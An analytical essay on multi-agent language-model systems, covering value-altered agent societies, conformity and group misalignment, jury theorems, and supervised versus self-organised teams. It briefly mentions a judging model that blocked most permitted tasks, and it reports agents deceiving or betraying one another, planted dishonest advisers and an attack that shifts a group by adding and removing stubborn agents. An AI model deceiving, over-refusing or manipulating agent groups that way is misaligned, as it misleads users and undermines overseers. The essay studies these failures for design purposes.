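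In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* objects that Armstrong refutes only the extreme view that all superintelligences designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals. This leaves open the more modest view that they would usually end up with such goals.

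Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. Some of them expect sound judgement to emerge because a very intelligent system might discover those truths, much as it discovers truths in physics, and then act on them. *A Testable Approach to AI Value Alignment* argues that if goals describe a discoverable property, systems could converge on the same values through reasoning and evidence. It imagines a superintelligence that arrives in the 1800s and permits slavery because people have aligned it with their own values. If that counts as a failure, matching a machine to the values of its time isn't enough.

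The weak point in the realist's argument is the step from knowing to acting. A fraudster can know that fraud is wrong and still commit it. The realist may answer that a *fully rational* agent would act on that knowledge. But a system could be brilliant at science and strategy without being fully rational in this sense, and it would be no less dangerous.

The slavery example shows a drawback of supervision, since a supervisor from the 1800s might have overruled a machine with better morals. But removing the supervisor would help only if the machine's morals were better, and people would first need a way to find that out.

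### An experiment that changed only the agents' values

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, tested what happens when agents with particular values have to live together. They put 25 agents, all based on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, in a simulated community with three factories. Each agent started with about eight units of resources and used about one a day. A factory with n workers produced this share of its maximum output, which the workers divided equally:

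share = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3(n − 6)))

Six workers therefore produced half the maximum, and ten produced 77 per cent. Even at full capacity, which they could never quite reach, the factories would have made only 25 units a day in total, too few to keep everyone alive for long.

The agents could work, explore, send messages, give resources away, spend them to create a new agent, or attack one another. A successful attack removed the victim and gave its resources to the attacker, while a failed attack had no effect. An attacker with two more units than its victim succeeded 88 per cent of the time.

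The researchers changed only a short passage in each agent's instructions. The passage either promoted or rejected one of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values. They usually ran each version three times.

| Change to every agent's instructions | What happened to the community |
|---|---|
| Reject benevolence | It quickly collapsed |
| Reject security | It quickly collapsed |
| Promote power | Its population stayed low, with more betrayal and deception |
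| Reject tradition | Its population rose briefly, then levelled off |
| Promote or reject conformity | Little changed |

In a version with 15 agents, the community did abruptly worse once somewhere between a quarter and a half of them rejected benevolence, so the effects were not proportional to the number of agents changed. A model from Mistral gave broadly similar results, and the finding about benevolence also held with 100 agents.

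Only the members' values changed in the experiment, and what happened to the group changed with them. This shows that members' values can make a large difference, but it does not show that a group inherits its judgement from its members, because some of the behaviour was already in the instructions. The agents who rejected benevolence treated each other badly, but they had been told to act "with indifference toward others' needs". Those who valued power did so too, and they had been told to pursue dominance.

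The results that nobody wrote into the instructions fit the idea of inheritance less well, because good members did not reliably make a good group. Agents who rejected power were told to value equality, fairness and mutual respect, yet their community became more fragile. Zhang and colleagues measured fragility by the gap between a community's stable population and the level below which it tended to collapse. The gap was 19 agents with unchanged instructions. It fell to 11.2 when half the agents rejected power and to 5.4 when half rejected benevolence, but rose to 21.4 when half rejected tradition. Benevolent agents also flattered each other more.

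The rules of the simulation also mattered, but the researchers kept them constant, so we can't tell how much. Axelrod's egoists cooperated because cheated players could retaliate. In this community, a successful attack killed the only agent with a direct reason to retaliate, and the survivors' memories went back just three days. If failed attacks had left the attacker worse off, or victims had survived, the same selfish agents might have behaved much better. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that scarcity makes cooperative values especially important in their simulation.

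They also measured mainly how many agents survived, which is not the same as sound judgement in any of the three senses, because a community can grow while treating some of its members badly.

Still, the experiment counts against the hope that interaction will make up for bad values. The agents who rejected benevolence could have traded help with each other, but they didn't do it enough to keep the community alive. The experiment also suggests that designers should test the group as a whole. Someone who checked each agent's values separately would probably have approved the ones who believed in equality and fairness, without noticing that their community was closer to collapse.

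## When pooling judgements helps, and how conformity spoils it

Agents who believed in fairness formed a fragile community, but a group can also be right far more often than any of its members. On questions of fact, this depends largely on whether the members judge independently.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out conditions under which pooling judgements helps. Several people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and no vote depends on any other. The majority is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and its probability of being right approaches one as the group grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Jury Theorems*, note that results of this kind form the technical core of the argument that democracies tend to make good decisions.

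Suppose each voter is right 60 per cent of the time. A majority of three voters is right if all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), which adds up to about 65 per cent. The same calculation gives about 75 per cent for 11 voters and 98 per cent for 101. Each voter is still wrong 40 per cent of the time, but a majority of 101 is wrong only if at least 51 voters are wrong on the same question.

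The theorem assumes that each voter is right more often than not. If each were right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 would be right about 2 per cent of the time. The theorem also assumes that voters judge independently. Suppose that in half of all cases, all 101 voters copy one member of the group. The group is then right 60 per cent of the time in those cases and 98 per cent in the rest, or 79 per cent overall.

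Milder copying can do more damage if the group is large. Suppose each voter separately copies the same outside leader one time in five. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right only if they don't copy and they judge correctly, which has probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. This is below half, so a big enough group will nearly always be wrong too. Overall, a majority of 101 such voters is right about 74 per cent of the time, and a majority of 10,001 is right only about 60 per cent of the time, the same as the leader alone.

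Voters can also make the same mistake without copying each other, for example when a whole jury believes a convincing liar. Copies of a language model are especially likely to share mistakes because they learned from the same data. Asking 101 copies is therefore much less informative than asking 101 people with different backgrounds.

### How honeybees stay partly independent

Honeybees looking for a new home have to rely on each other's reports. Most bees in a swarm never visit any of the possible sites, and most of those that do visit only one, according to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams*. Yet swarms consistently agree on the best site.

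A scout that has found a site returns and performs a *waggle dance*, which indicates where the site is. The better the site seems to her, the more intensely she dances. Other scouts follow the directions but inspect the site before dancing for it, so they rely on each other to find sites and judge the quality for themselves. If one scout overrates a damp hole, she will send it more visitors, but most of them will dance weakly and the hole will lose support. A pheromone trail has no such check, because ants strengthen it just by walking along it.

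Early support also wears off. *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups* describes how some scouts stop dancing and others switch to a different site. Scouts committed to one site may also give a *stop signal* to a bee dancing for another, and a bee that receives several becomes uncommitted again. The swarm decides when the number of scouts committed to one site reaches a threshold called the *quorum*. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* gives a mathematical model of the whole process. No bee has to compare all the sites or count all the supporters. A lower quorum would save time but make it easier for a mediocre site to win through a lucky early lead.

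The scouts are only partly independent because the dances affect how many of them inspect each site. *Nature of collective decision-making by simple yes/no decision units* simulates a group that counts approvals and ignores rejections. A site approved by 20 of its 100 visitors therefore beats a site approved by all 10 of its visitors. The simulated groups chose correctly less often when visitors were spread more unevenly across the sites.

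### Agreeing when no answer is right

Conformity is useful when the members of a group need to agree but it doesn't matter what they agree on. Two robots that meet in an aisle must both keep left or both keep right. In *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (*Science Advances*, 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tested whether language models can reach this kind of agreement with nobody in charge.

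Half the agents started with one meaningless label and half with another. The researchers then picked one agent at a time, showed it the other agents' current labels and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory, no reward and no instruction to agree.

Let *m* be the margin between the two labels, meaning the share of agents with the first minus the share with the second. It runs from 1, when everyone has the first label, to −1, when everyone has the second. For nearly all of the ten models, the probability of choosing the first label closely followed this formula:

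P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The number β, which the researchers call the *majority force*, measures how strongly an agent conforms. At β = 0, an agent chooses at random. At β = 2, it joins the larger side 69 per cent of the time when the group is split 30 to 20, and 92 per cent when it is split 40 to 10.

Under this formula, large groups may never fully agree. Even when everyone else has the same label, an agent still picks the other one with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)), which is 1.8 per cent at β = 2. In a group of 50, about one agent dissents at a time, so there will soon be a moment when none does. In a group of 1,000, about 18 dissent at a time, so all of them will almost never agree at once. Full agreement therefore requires β to be above roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and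 3.5 for 1,000.

The largest group that could agree had about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still agreed at 1,000, the largest size tested. Informal human groups usually hold together only up to a few hundred people, but the comparison is loose because people don't normally coordinate by reading a complete list of each other's choices. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that "a basic ingredient is in place", but did not claim that agents can already work together on complex tasks.

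### A majority against the group's own leaning

Meaningless labels leave nothing to get wrong. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with 100 pairs of opposing opinions. Most were political, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", and a few were trivial, such as "pizza" and "pasta". They tested nine models, in groups of 50 agents that all ran the same model. The formula needed one more term:

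P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

Here *h* is the model's bias. A positive *h* favours the first opinion and has the same effect as adding *h* to the margin. With 50 agents, a bias of 0.1 is equivalent to two or three agents switching to the first opinion.

At β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent that reads an evenly split list chooses the favoured opinion 60 per cent of the time, as do the voters in the Condorcet example. If 101 of these agents each read an evenly split list before answering, the majority would choose the favoured opinion about 98 per cent of the time. But the list may start uneven, and it is rarely even after the first few answers.

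Suppose 45 of the 50 agents start out opposed to the favoured opinion, so that m = −0.8. With a bias of 0.1, the next agent chooses the favoured opinion with probability ½[tanh(−1.4) + 1], or 5.7 per cent. That is below its current support of 10 per cent, so support tends to shrink. With a bias of 0.4, the probability is 16.8 per cent, so support tends to grow. This table repeats the calculation, assuming for simplicity that all the agents choose again at once.

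| Round | Support for the favoured opinion, h = 0.1 | Support for the favoured opinion, h = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 5.7% | 16.8% |
| 2 | 4.1% | 25.8% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 41.7% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 71.8% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 96.6% |

With the weaker bias, about 48 of the 50 agents end up with the opinion the model is biased against, but the group returns to the favoured opinion when the bias is stronger.

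To find where one outcome gives way to the other, note that support stops changing when the next margin equals the present one:

m = tanh(β(m + h))

If β is above 1 and *h* is positive but small, this equation has a stable solution with a negative *m*, which is a lasting majority against the bias. As *h* increases, that solution eventually disappears. Just before it does, the curve on the right only touches the straight line on the left, so the two have the same slope. The line's slope is 1 and the curve's is β(1 − m²), which gives m = −√(1 − 1/β). Putting this back into the equation gives the largest bias that a contrary majority can withstand:

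threshold = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β)

(Here artanh is the inverse of tanh.) At β = 2 the threshold is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27, so a contrary majority persists at h = 0.1 but not at h = 0.4. At β = 3 the threshold is 0.43, so the majority would persist at both values of h. At β = 1 or below, no contrary majority can last.

The outcome also depends on how many agents start on the wrong side. At β = 2 and h = 0.1, the group of 50 tends to recover if fewer than about 30 do, and to get stuck if more do.

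The experiments matched the theory well. When groups of agents running Google's Gemma 3 27B started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always moved to self-identification. When 45 of the 50 agents started with biological sex classification, almost every group stayed with it. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the groups always returned to renewable energy. The formula implies that a contrary majority could persist on about 60 per cent of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and on about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini.

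Agents that join a group temporarily can have a lasting effect on its position. The researchers added 35 agents that always supported "biological sex classification" to a group of 50 and later removed them. By then the group had changed sides, and it did not change back. For some pairs, stubborn agents making up less than 10 per cent of the group were enough. An attacker could therefore change a group's position without modifying any of its models, by adding stubborn agents and removing them before anyone checks.

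### What "misaligned" means here

De Marzo and colleagues call these groups "collectively misaligned", by which they mean, unusually, that a group settles on the opposite of what it would have chosen from an even start. By that definition, a group that would have chosen pasta but settles on pizza is misaligned. So is a group whose model leans towards something cruel but whose decent majority stays opposed to it. The 60 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how often groups will act against human values. It does support their more general warning that testing agents one at a time can't guarantee how a group will behave.

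The set-up also encouraged conformity. Each agent received a list of opinions that gave no reasons and left out its own previous answer. The researchers had turned off or minimised reasoning in the models that offered it. An agent with no other basis for an answer may as well follow the list. Rewording the prompt didn't change the shape of the curve, but it could move a particular pair of opinions across the threshold.

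Larger groups will probably not solve the problem. In the *Science Advances* study, the majority force mostly got weaker as groups grew. In the later study, which used newer models, the force stayed about the same or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents, while the bias tended to shrink. Both trends make it easier for a group to get stuck. Larger models within the same family also tended to conform more.

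Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found an even odder effect of size. According to a summary by their university, City St George's, individual Llama agents preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more settled on "gay". A researcher who tested only groups of up to five would have missed the reversal.

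### Agreement without influence

Agents can also agree when they hardly influence each other. In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) arranged copies of a small language model on a square grid, each in the state "yes" or "no". As in the density classification task, each agent had only local information. It read the states of its four nearest neighbours and then chose its own.

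De Nobili tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and estimated two numbers for each. One is the model's own leaning, *h*, and the other is the pull of a single neighbour, *J*. If *k* is the number of neighbours that have the favoured answer minus the number that don't, then

log-odds of choosing the favoured answer = 2(h + Jk)

In all three models, the leaning was much stronger than the pull of a neighbour. Neighbours had the most influence on Llama 3.1 8B, where *J* was about 0.35 and *h* about 2.8 when its output was least random. If all four neighbours have the other answer, *k* is −4 and the log-odds are 2(2.8 − 1.4) = 2.8, so the agent still chooses its favoured answer 94 per cent of the time.

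De Nobili calls the result "consensus by shared preference". Even if hundreds of agents agree, their agreement is no better evidence than asking one agent hundreds of times. Keeping the agents apart would not help, just as it would not help a jury whose members all believe the same liar.

The finding appears to conflict with the strong conformity that De Marzo and colleagues measured, but differences between the experiments could explain this. De Nobili's models were smaller, and each agent had 4 neighbours to follow instead of 49. De Nobili's use of the words "yes" and "no" probably mattered too. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), the preprint of the *Science Advances* paper, reports that models preferred "yes" so strongly that the researchers used random letters instead. De Nobili swapped the two words in half the runs, which helps measure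 the preference but doesn't remove it from any single run. The ratio between the two forces evidently depends heavily on the model and the question.

De Nobili also suggests that agreement becomes real evidence once the neighbours' influence is at least as strong as the shared leaning. That seems too generous, because agents that copy each other don't add much evidence either, as the example of the 101 voters shows. Agreement is the strongest evidence when the agents reached it separately, from different information or by different methods.

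### Wrong advice on factual questions

Opinions and labels have no correct answer, so these experiments can't show how much conformity reduces accuracy. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*. One agent made the final decision after reading answers and one-sentence reasons from five advisers. The researchers secretly told some of the advisers to argue for a particular wrong answer.

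The table gives the percentage of questions that the deciding agent got right. The exam questions cover science, mathematics and engineering, and each has ten options. Each passage is a short text about people of different ethnic groups and contains the answer, so the agent only had to read it. OpenAI's o4-mini is a reasoning model, and its dishonest advisers ran GPT-4o.

| Dishonest advisers (out of 5) | GPT-4o, exam questions | GPT-4o, passages | o4-mini, passages |
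|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 51% | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 48% | 98% | 99% |
| 3 | 41% | 79% | 88% |
| 4 | 29% | 60% | 83% |
| 5 | 20% | 52% | 72% |

Pooling helped when the advisers were honest. GPT-4o got 47 per cent of the exam questions right by itself and 54 per cent after reading five honest answers from copies of itself. Its accuracy held up fairly well when one or two advisers lied but dropped sharply when most did. Reasoning made o4-mini more resistant to the false answers but did not fully protect it.

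Some of this comes from the prompt, which told the deciding agent to choose "based on the responses generated by other agents" and not to explain its choice. That is close to asking it to report what the advisers thought. Deferring to five advisers who all agree is also reasonable if they are as able as the deciding agent and have no reason to lie. But that hardly justifies getting a question wrong when the answer is in the passage.

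A single dishonest adviser could also do harm by writing at length. When the adviser wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy on passages that contained the answer fell by about 10 percentage points. The agent was apparently responding to the amount of text supporting an answer instead of the quality of the argument.

### Voting before talking

A group can mislead itself even when none of its members lie. In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) asked the agents in a malfunctioning team to work out which part of the system was at fault. In one version, each agent reviewed the session alone and then voted privately. In another, each agent also read the others' reviews before voting.

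The difference was largest in an automated trading system with twelve agents. When these agents ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and voted independently, their combined verdict was right in 85 per cent of cases, although only 35 per cent of the individual votes were exactly right. The agents' mistakes presumably differed enough not to accumulate. When the agents read each other's reviews first, the combined verdict was right in only 36 per cent of cases. It was also unanimous in 55 per cent of cases, which had never happened when they voted independently.

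The cause was a harmless oddity in one analyst's data feed, which contained financial results from the future. Most of the reviews mentioned it. An agent voting by itself usually named the problem it considered most serious, which was nearly always the real fault. After reading that most of the others had noticed the odd data, it tended to accuse that analyst as well, so the analyst was accused as often as the real culprit.

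Sharing reviews made no significant difference to accuracy in the study's other two sets of tests, which had no such distraction. But unanimity increased in every test, whether or not the verdicts improved. A supervisor who took unanimity as a sign of reliability would have been most confident in the version that did worst.

Collecting every agent's answer before any agent sees the others' is an easy precaution against conformity. It doesn't remove mistakes that all the agents share, so it works better when they use different models or different sources of information. The agents may still need to exchange information afterwards if each has some that the others lack.

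### When discussion makes harm more acceptable

Groups can also shift on moral questions. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models moral dilemmas in which harming one person would benefit several others. The dilemmas were either *personal*, with direct harm such as pushing someone to their death to save five people, or *impersonal*, with indirect harm such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves the rest.

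The agents rated how acceptable the harmful choice was on a scale from 1 to 7. Some did this alone. Others worked in pairs or groups of three, all copies of the same model, and discussed the dilemma for six rounds as they tried to reach a shared judgement.

In personal dilemmas, the groups rated harm as more acceptable than agents alone did, with about 1.8 times the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale. Ratings in impersonal dilemmas did not change significantly. Pairs and groups of three shifted by similar amounts overall. Of the six models, Gemma 3 shifted the most, while GPT-4.1 shifted significantly only in groups of three.

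Human groups move in the same direction, but apparently for a different reason. Earlier research found that people in groups pay more attention to the consequences of an action. The groups of language models either gave less weight to moral rules or became more impartial between strangers and people they knew, depending on the model.

It is harder to judge whether the shift is a fault than whether a trading team blamed the wrong analyst, because there is no agreed answer to compare it with. Condorcet's theorem doesn't help, because it assumes that one of the options is correct.

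A utilitarian, who judges actions by their effect on everyone's welfare, might think the discussion improved the agents. A push and a switch can kill the same number of people, so an agent that accepts one and rejects the other is responding to a difference that a utilitarian considers irrelevant. Impartiality is also widely thought to be a virtue. But anyone who believes it is wrong to use a person as a mere means will think the discussion made the agents worse. Keshmirian and colleagues worry about groups of medical agents that become willing to sacrifice a patient for the greater good. A hospital would have good reason to reject such agents even without settling the philosophical argument, because its patients have not agreed to be treated that way.

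The shift is a practical problem whichever side is right, because a developer who approved one agent's answers would get different answers from a team of them. It isn't necessarily a defect, though. Copies of a model can't tell each other new facts about a dilemma, but one may think of an argument the others missed, and discussion is meant to let good arguments change minds. The shift would be a fault if agents changed their answers only because others had.

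One could test this by giving a single agent all the arguments from a group's discussion, without revealing how many agents supported each one. The agent would also need as much time to think as the group had, because six more rounds of thinking might change its rating on their own. If the agent shifted as far as the group did, the arguments would explain the shift, and people could judge them on their merits. If it didn't, the group was probably just conforming, and its verdict would deserve no more weight than one agent's.

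## Errors and performance in supervised and self-organised agent teams

Most teams of agents divide a job into parts, and one bad part can spoil the whole, whereas the mistakes of jurors answering one question together can cancel out. The performance of a team that divides its work depends on how many errors it makes and whether anyone catches them before they reach the final result.

### How errors add up

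Suppose a job has ten subtasks, an agent gets each one wrong 5 per cent of the time, and a single error ruins the result. The job succeeds only if all ten subtasks are right, which has probability 0.95¹⁰, or 60 per cent. The team therefore fails 40 per cent of the time. Now add a checker that catches three errors in four and has them repaired. Uncaught errors fall to 1.25 per cent per subtask, and the team fails only 12 per cent of the time. In general,

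chance of failure = 1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ

where n is the number of subtasks, p is the agent's error rate and q is the share of errors that the checker misses. Long jobs remain risky even with a checker. With 50 subtasks, the team fails 92 per cent of the time without one and 47 per cent of the time with one.

The formula assumes that errors on different subtasks are independent, that the checker is equally likely to miss any of them, and that it never rejects correct work. The last assumption is optimistic, since the judging model that Xiao and colleagues tested kept an agent from finishing most of its permitted tasks.

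The assumption about missed errors matters most, because developers often use the same model as worker and checker. If the worker "remembers" a software function that doesn't exist, another copy of the model may well remember it too. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, gives the corrected rate of uncaught errors:

pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Here q is the chance that the checker would approve a wrong answer on a given subtask. The correlation ρ measures how strongly the subtasks that would fool the checker coincide with those the worker gets wrong. In the example, a correlation of 0.1 raises the team's failure rate from 12 to 20 per cent, and 0.2 raises it to 27 per cent. At about 0.4, the highest value possible with these error rates, the checker misses every mistake the worker makes and the failure rate is back at 40 per cent.

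A different model would probably make a better checker, even if it were no more capable. A different kind of check, such as running the code, may be better still, because it will expose a missing function even if both models are confident that the function exists.

### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared real teams. (They are a different group from the Kim and colleagues who studied debates inside a single model.) They tested five architectures:

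- A *single agent* does the whole job.
- *Independent* agents work in parallel without communicating, and the system joins their outputs together without comparing them.
- In a *centralised* team, an orchestrator divides up the work, cross-checks the results and combines them.
- In a *decentralised* team, all the agents exchange messages in rounds of debate and try to reach a consensus.
- A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator, but its agents can also message each other.

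The researchers ran these architectures with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, for a total of 260 configurations. Every architecture had the same tools and instructions. The table gives results for five of the six sets. The changes are relative to the single agent's success rate, so +80.8 per cent in finance means that the success rate rose from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent.

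| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

On the sixth set of tasks, which agents carried out at a computer's command line, centralised teams did 19 per cent worse than a single agent and independent teams did 2 per cent better.

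From the logs, finance and crafting seem to have come out so differently because the finance work divides into parts that agents can do separately and the crafting work does not. To judge the effect of a merger, one agent can read the regulatory news while a second reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and the orchestrator then combines their findings. To craft a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. When a centralised team was given this task, only the third agent did anything necessary. The first researched the recipe, which takes a single step, and the second checked an inventory that every agent could already see.

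Decentralised teams had a small advantage in web browsing, where several agents can follow different leads at once. They answered about three more questions per hundred correctly.

The most reliable pattern in the data is that teams add little once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. The rule isn't exact, since decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent at office work, where the single agent succeeded 63 per cent of the time. The newest models in the main experiment date from 2025. Today's models can do many more tasks alone, so teams would presumably add less on these tests, though they might still help with harder jobs.

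The researchers also gave every architecture the same total budget for reasoning, which the members of a team had to share and partly used up on messages. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, while a centralised team took 28 and a hybrid team 44. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how to divide a fixed budget, but weaker evidence about teams in which every extra agent gets a full budget of its own.

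### What the figure of 17.2 measures

Kim and colleagues also report a "trace-level error amplification" of 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised teams, relative to 1 for a single agent. Single agents already failed more than half the time, so the 17.2 can't mean that independent agents make 17 times as many mistakes as a single agent.

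The researchers analysed the text in the agents' logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. This measure is slightly odd for independent teams, which don't coordinate and in which the same study found no coordination failures. The measure did not by itself significantly predict success once the statistical model included the other features of a team.

The more natural measure of error amplification is a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's. The researchers put this ratio at only about 1.1 to 1.3. On average, single agents succeeded 47 per cent of the time, decentralised teams 48 per cent, centralised teams 46 per cent and independent teams 37 per cent. These averages suggest that independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents, while centralised and decentralised teams failed about as often as single agents.

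Checking still reduced some kinds of mistakes. Independent teams omitted necessary information at a rate of 24 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for decentralised teams and 8 per cent for centralised ones. Architectures with some form of checking reduced factual errors by an average of 23 per cent, which is useful but far less than three errors in four. In the ten-subtask example, a reduction of 23 per cent would lower the failure rate from 40 to 33 per cent.

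The decentralised teams had no orchestrator, and their agents checked each other's work in debate. Teams can therefore check their work without an orchestrator, although the orchestrator caught more of these mistakes than debate did.

The researchers also built a statistical model to predict how well a configuration would do. It explained about 37 per cent of the variation in success among configurations left out of the fitting (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A version that used only the AI model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained almost as much (0.360). The full model was better at ranking architectures, and identified the best one in 87 per cent of held-out cases, but those cases came from the same six sets of tasks used to fit it. It predicted success rates poorly on a set of tasks that had been left out entirely.

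### A self-organised team that beat an orchestrator

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, March 2026) seems to favour the opposite design. Dochkina ran more than 20,000 tasks with eight models and teams of 4 to 256 agents. The main comparison was between four protocols, or sets of rules for coordinating a team. The scores below come from a pilot on difficult tasks with eight agents, all running the small model GPT-4.1-mini.

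| Protocol | How agents get their roles | What they know when they start | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Each chooses its own, in a fixed order | The finished work of all earlier agents | 0.724 |
| Coordinator | One agent assigns them | Their assignments | 0.640 |
| Broadcast | Each announces a plan, then decides | The other agents' plans | 0.510 |
| Shared | All choose at the same time | Which roles agents took in earlier tasks | 0.503 |

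Another language model scored each answer from 1 to 4 for accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness. The final score is the total divided by 16, so the lowest possible score is 0.25.

The fully autonomous protocol, Shared, scored lowest. Its agents couldn't see what the others were doing at that moment, so they often took on the same role. The winning protocol let agents choose a role or sit out, but they acted in an order set from outside. Like the timed switch in Fukś's rings of cells, this order is a small piece of imposed design on which the rest of the system depends. The result therefore supports removing the hierarchy, but not removing all structure.

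Sequential also beat Coordinator in a larger test with 16 agents and tasks that had several dependent phases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.875 with Sequential and 0.767 with Coordinator, DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0.829 and 0.738, and GLM-5 scored 0.800 and 0.713. Claude's score was 14 per cent higher with Sequential, a difference of just under 2 points out of 16.

Dochkina attributes Sequential's advantage over Coordinator to agents choosing their own roles and seeing finished work. But the comparison changes both at once. Coordinator assigns roles and has agents work in parallel, so they can't build on one another's results. Sequential's advantage could come mainly from agents reading what earlier agents had done.

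Another of the study's experiments, which compared free and fixed roles in teams of eight, supports that reading. Claude did only 3.5 per cent better with free roles (0.594 against 0.574), and GLM-5 did 9.6 per cent worse (0.519 against 0.574). Dochkina concludes that self-organisation works only above a certain level of capability and that weaker models need fixed roles. Yet GLM-5 gained 12 per cent from Sequential in the larger test, and the even smaller GPT-4.1-mini did best with it in the pilot. If weaker models can't handle free roles but still benefit from Sequential, the benefit probably comes from the finished work.

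The evidence on conformity favoured keeping agents apart until they had answered because those agents were voting on the same question, and voters are most useful if they don't copy each other. Agents who divide a job, however, need to know which parts others have already done. Sequential teams could still suffer from conformity if an early agent made a convincing mistake and later ones built on it.

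Running agents one after another is also slow. If each agent needs a minute, 16 agents take 16 minutes, whereas a coordinator could assign the work in one minute and the agents could do it in parallel in the next.

Quality was about the same with 64 agents as with 256, and in the largest teams about 45 per cent of the agents did not take part. The tasks were the easiest in the study, and even the smaller teams scored 0.96 on them, so there was hardly any room for improvement.

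The study's two larger limitations are that all the tasks were synthetic and no human graded the answers. A judging model may score longer answers higher, and agents that can add to each other's work may well produce them. The four scored qualities also leave out moral acceptability and restraint. Scores fell sharply on tasks where people's interests conflicted, such as a dispute between a chief executive, the lawyers and the finance director. These tasks come closest to requiring judgement, and Claude's score with Sequential dropped from 0.875 to 0.594 on them.

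### Assigning work and checking it

Kim and colleagues' best architecture for financial analysis had an orchestrator, while in Dochkina's study a team with an orchestrator performed worse than a team without one. The two orchestrators had different jobs, so the results don't conflict. The table compares three teams from each study.

| Team | Who divides up the work | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
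| Independent | Nobody | Nobody |
| Centralised | The orchestrator | The orchestrator |
| Decentralised | The agents, in discussion | The agents, in discussion |
| Coordinator | The orchestrator | Nobody |
| Sequential | Each agent, on its turn | Nobody has to, but later agents can see earlier work |
| Shared | Each agent, separately | Nobody |

Assigning work and checking it are separate functions of supervision. A supervisor who assigns work has to know in advance which agent should do each part, and a wrong assignment can leave three agents making one wall. A supervisor who only checks work, such as the engineer with a veto over the warehouse's planning code, can do so with much less knowledge.

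Dochkina's result counts against assigning roles to agents, at least when the assigned agents can't see each other's work. None of the four protocols included a supervisor who reviewed the output, so the result provides no evidence against checking it. A company could let its agents choose their own roles and still have somebody approve their work.

In both studies, the worst results mostly came from teams whose members could not see each other's current work. This was true of the independent teams in five of Kim and colleagues' six sets of tasks, and of Shared and Broadcast. But neither study varied assigning and checking separately. To do that, researchers would need to test the same team with only an assigning orchestrator, with only a checker, with both, and with neither, while giving the agents the same information in all four versions.

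The orchestrator doesn't have to be the strongest member of the team. On the web-browsing tasks, Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models from the same company. For all three companies, centralised teams did better with strong workers and a weak orchestrator than with weak workers and a strong orchestrator. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator with strong workers also beat a team made up entirely of strong models, by 42 to 32 per cent. These results only measure accuracy on one kind of task, and a weak orchestrator might be much worse at noticing that a capable worker was hiding something.

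Arora, Joel and colleagues found in *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (2025) that centralised teams are not inherently safer against harmful requests.

### Three rings of authority

Despite the title of the paper, Dochkina wants people to keep a good deal of control. The paper proposes to divide authority over a self-organising team into three rings:

1. Only humans may change the core, which consists of the team's mission, its values and the agents' right to sit out a task.
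2. The system may propose changes to standards, such as performance measures and audits, but humans must approve them.
3. The system alone controls the details of coordination, such as how many tasks to handle at once, and may experiment with them.

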